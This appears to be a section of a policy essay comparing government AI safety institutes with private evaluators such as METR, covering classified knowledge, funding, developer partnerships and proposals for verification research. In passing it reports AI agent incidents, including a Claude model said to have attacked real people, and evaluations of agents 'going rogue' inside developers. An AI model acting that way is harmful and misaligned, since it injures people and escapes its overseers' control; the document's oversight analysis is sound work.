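Classified knowledge is the government contribution that a private evaluator would find hardest to replace. Anthropic uses a classifier on real conversations that incorporates a list of warning signs from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, and a non-profit couldn't lawfully have compiled the same list from secret files. The NSA's classified cyber benchmark could become a second example, but no results from it are public. A government can also share such knowledge with outsiders who have security clearances. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to use as assessors, such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, already work with the agencies that run the benchmark.

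Standing with ministers is a smaller advantage than it sounds. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by Britain's AI minister, cited UK AISI's measurements of how quickly models' cyber skills were growing, then discussed the summer's incidents with AI agents, including the institute's own. METR's president has also addressed politicians, at the invitation of a Senate subcommittee, in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026). UK AISI's officials can advise the Prime Minister without waiting for an invitation, which probably matters most in an emergency. But belonging to a government doesn't guarantee a hearing. CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the export controls in June.

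Comparing developers doesn't require a government either. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, a wider range of American companies than UK AISI's published findings cover. But developers have discussed barring private evaluators from working inside two companies at once. If they did, a state institute might become the only body able to compare developers using inside information.

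Long-term funding is a stronger argument for government research in Britain than for government research in general. UK AISI has a budget set for several years, whereas CAISI has relied partly on a one-off award. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, around 80% of UK AISI's annual budget and at least five times CAISI's regular funding. That money may have to last several years, and donors can lose interest. But in 2026 a research programme at METR would have looked at least as secure as one at CAISI.

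### Whether the partnerships mainly lend credibility

Critics of the partnerships have a good example in a letter of 4 December 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). The business committee had asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's November assessment. White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused because the information was commercially sensitive, but accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. White ended the letter by saying that the company greatly valued its partnership with the UK government, including its work with UK AISI.

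A developer withheld evidence from Parliament and, in the same letter, mentioned its cooperation with the state. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied that day. He argued that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers put competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

The broader objection to the partnerships is about incentives. A developer that shares a model gets expert testing and a government's name in its system card. It gives up little, because it can release the model with known weaknesses, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, and can refuse access next time. A government that depends on this goodwill has a reason not to pass laws the developer dislikes. Three years after the Bletchley summit, Britain still has no legal power to make developers share their models.

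The best reply is that UK AISI has used its position to damage its partners' reputations, so a company that only wanted an endorsement would have been better off without the institute. In August 2026, the institute told the public that a Claude model had attacked real people, which also hurt its own reputation somewhat. It later published its investigation alongside Anthropic's analysis so readers could compare the two.

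The partnerships don't seem to have stopped calls for regulation either. The minister told Parliament about the incidents, and the committee asked for access powers after hearing from both developers and the institute. If UK AISI closed, developers could still cite METR or auditors they had hired, but the public would lose a tester whose staff are paid from taxes.

This reply works for UK AISI's published tests, since readers can see what the institute found, but not for CAISI's recent tests of American models, which a company can point to even though outsiders can't check the results. It is weakest for the general memoranda, which associate a company with the government but require almost no safety work. There is also no well-documented case of a developer postponing a launch because of an institute's finding. Such a case would be strong evidence that the tests constrain companies.

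### Relying less on early access

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls UK AISI highly effective but says it depends too much on seeing models before release. The institute relies on developers' goodwill, and the 17-day interruption in September and October showed that it can't count on early access. The paper recommends that the institute put less emphasis on pre-release tests and develop work that developers can't stop.

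One of their proposals is to support private British testing firms. Inspect, UK AISI's free testing program, could become the industry's standard tool. The institute could help set competence requirements for testers of AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could then certify firms that meet them. This would take UK AISI beyond its current remit, so ministers would have to agree. Like auditors, certified firms would also have a conflict of interest if the companies they tested paid them, though less so where the government was the customer.

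Another proposal is to work with ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research, on verification and on ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain could act as an honest broker because it isn't one of the two AI superpowers. Verification research would address a problem METR ran into. If an evaluator could prove how a company divided its computing power without revealing anything else, the company would have less reason to drop the check.

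Their advice that UK AISI should avoid becoming a research funder is less convincing. The institute already funds research through the Alignment Project, and most of that research doesn't depend on early access to anyone's models. Ending that funding would make the institute more dependent on developers.

The business committee's list of gaps suggests a different remedy, a legal power to demand access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that only legislation could give UK AISI this power. It would help when a company didn't want to cooperate, but much less when the White House had asked the company to withhold a model.

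UK AISI's best alignment study supports a narrower version of their argument. The investigators needed the model's full reasoning and a version without cyber filters, but they didn't need early access, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5 the month before the July incident. An institute that kept this deeper access could still do the same kind of alignment research with less time with models before launch, though its safeguards work would suffer.
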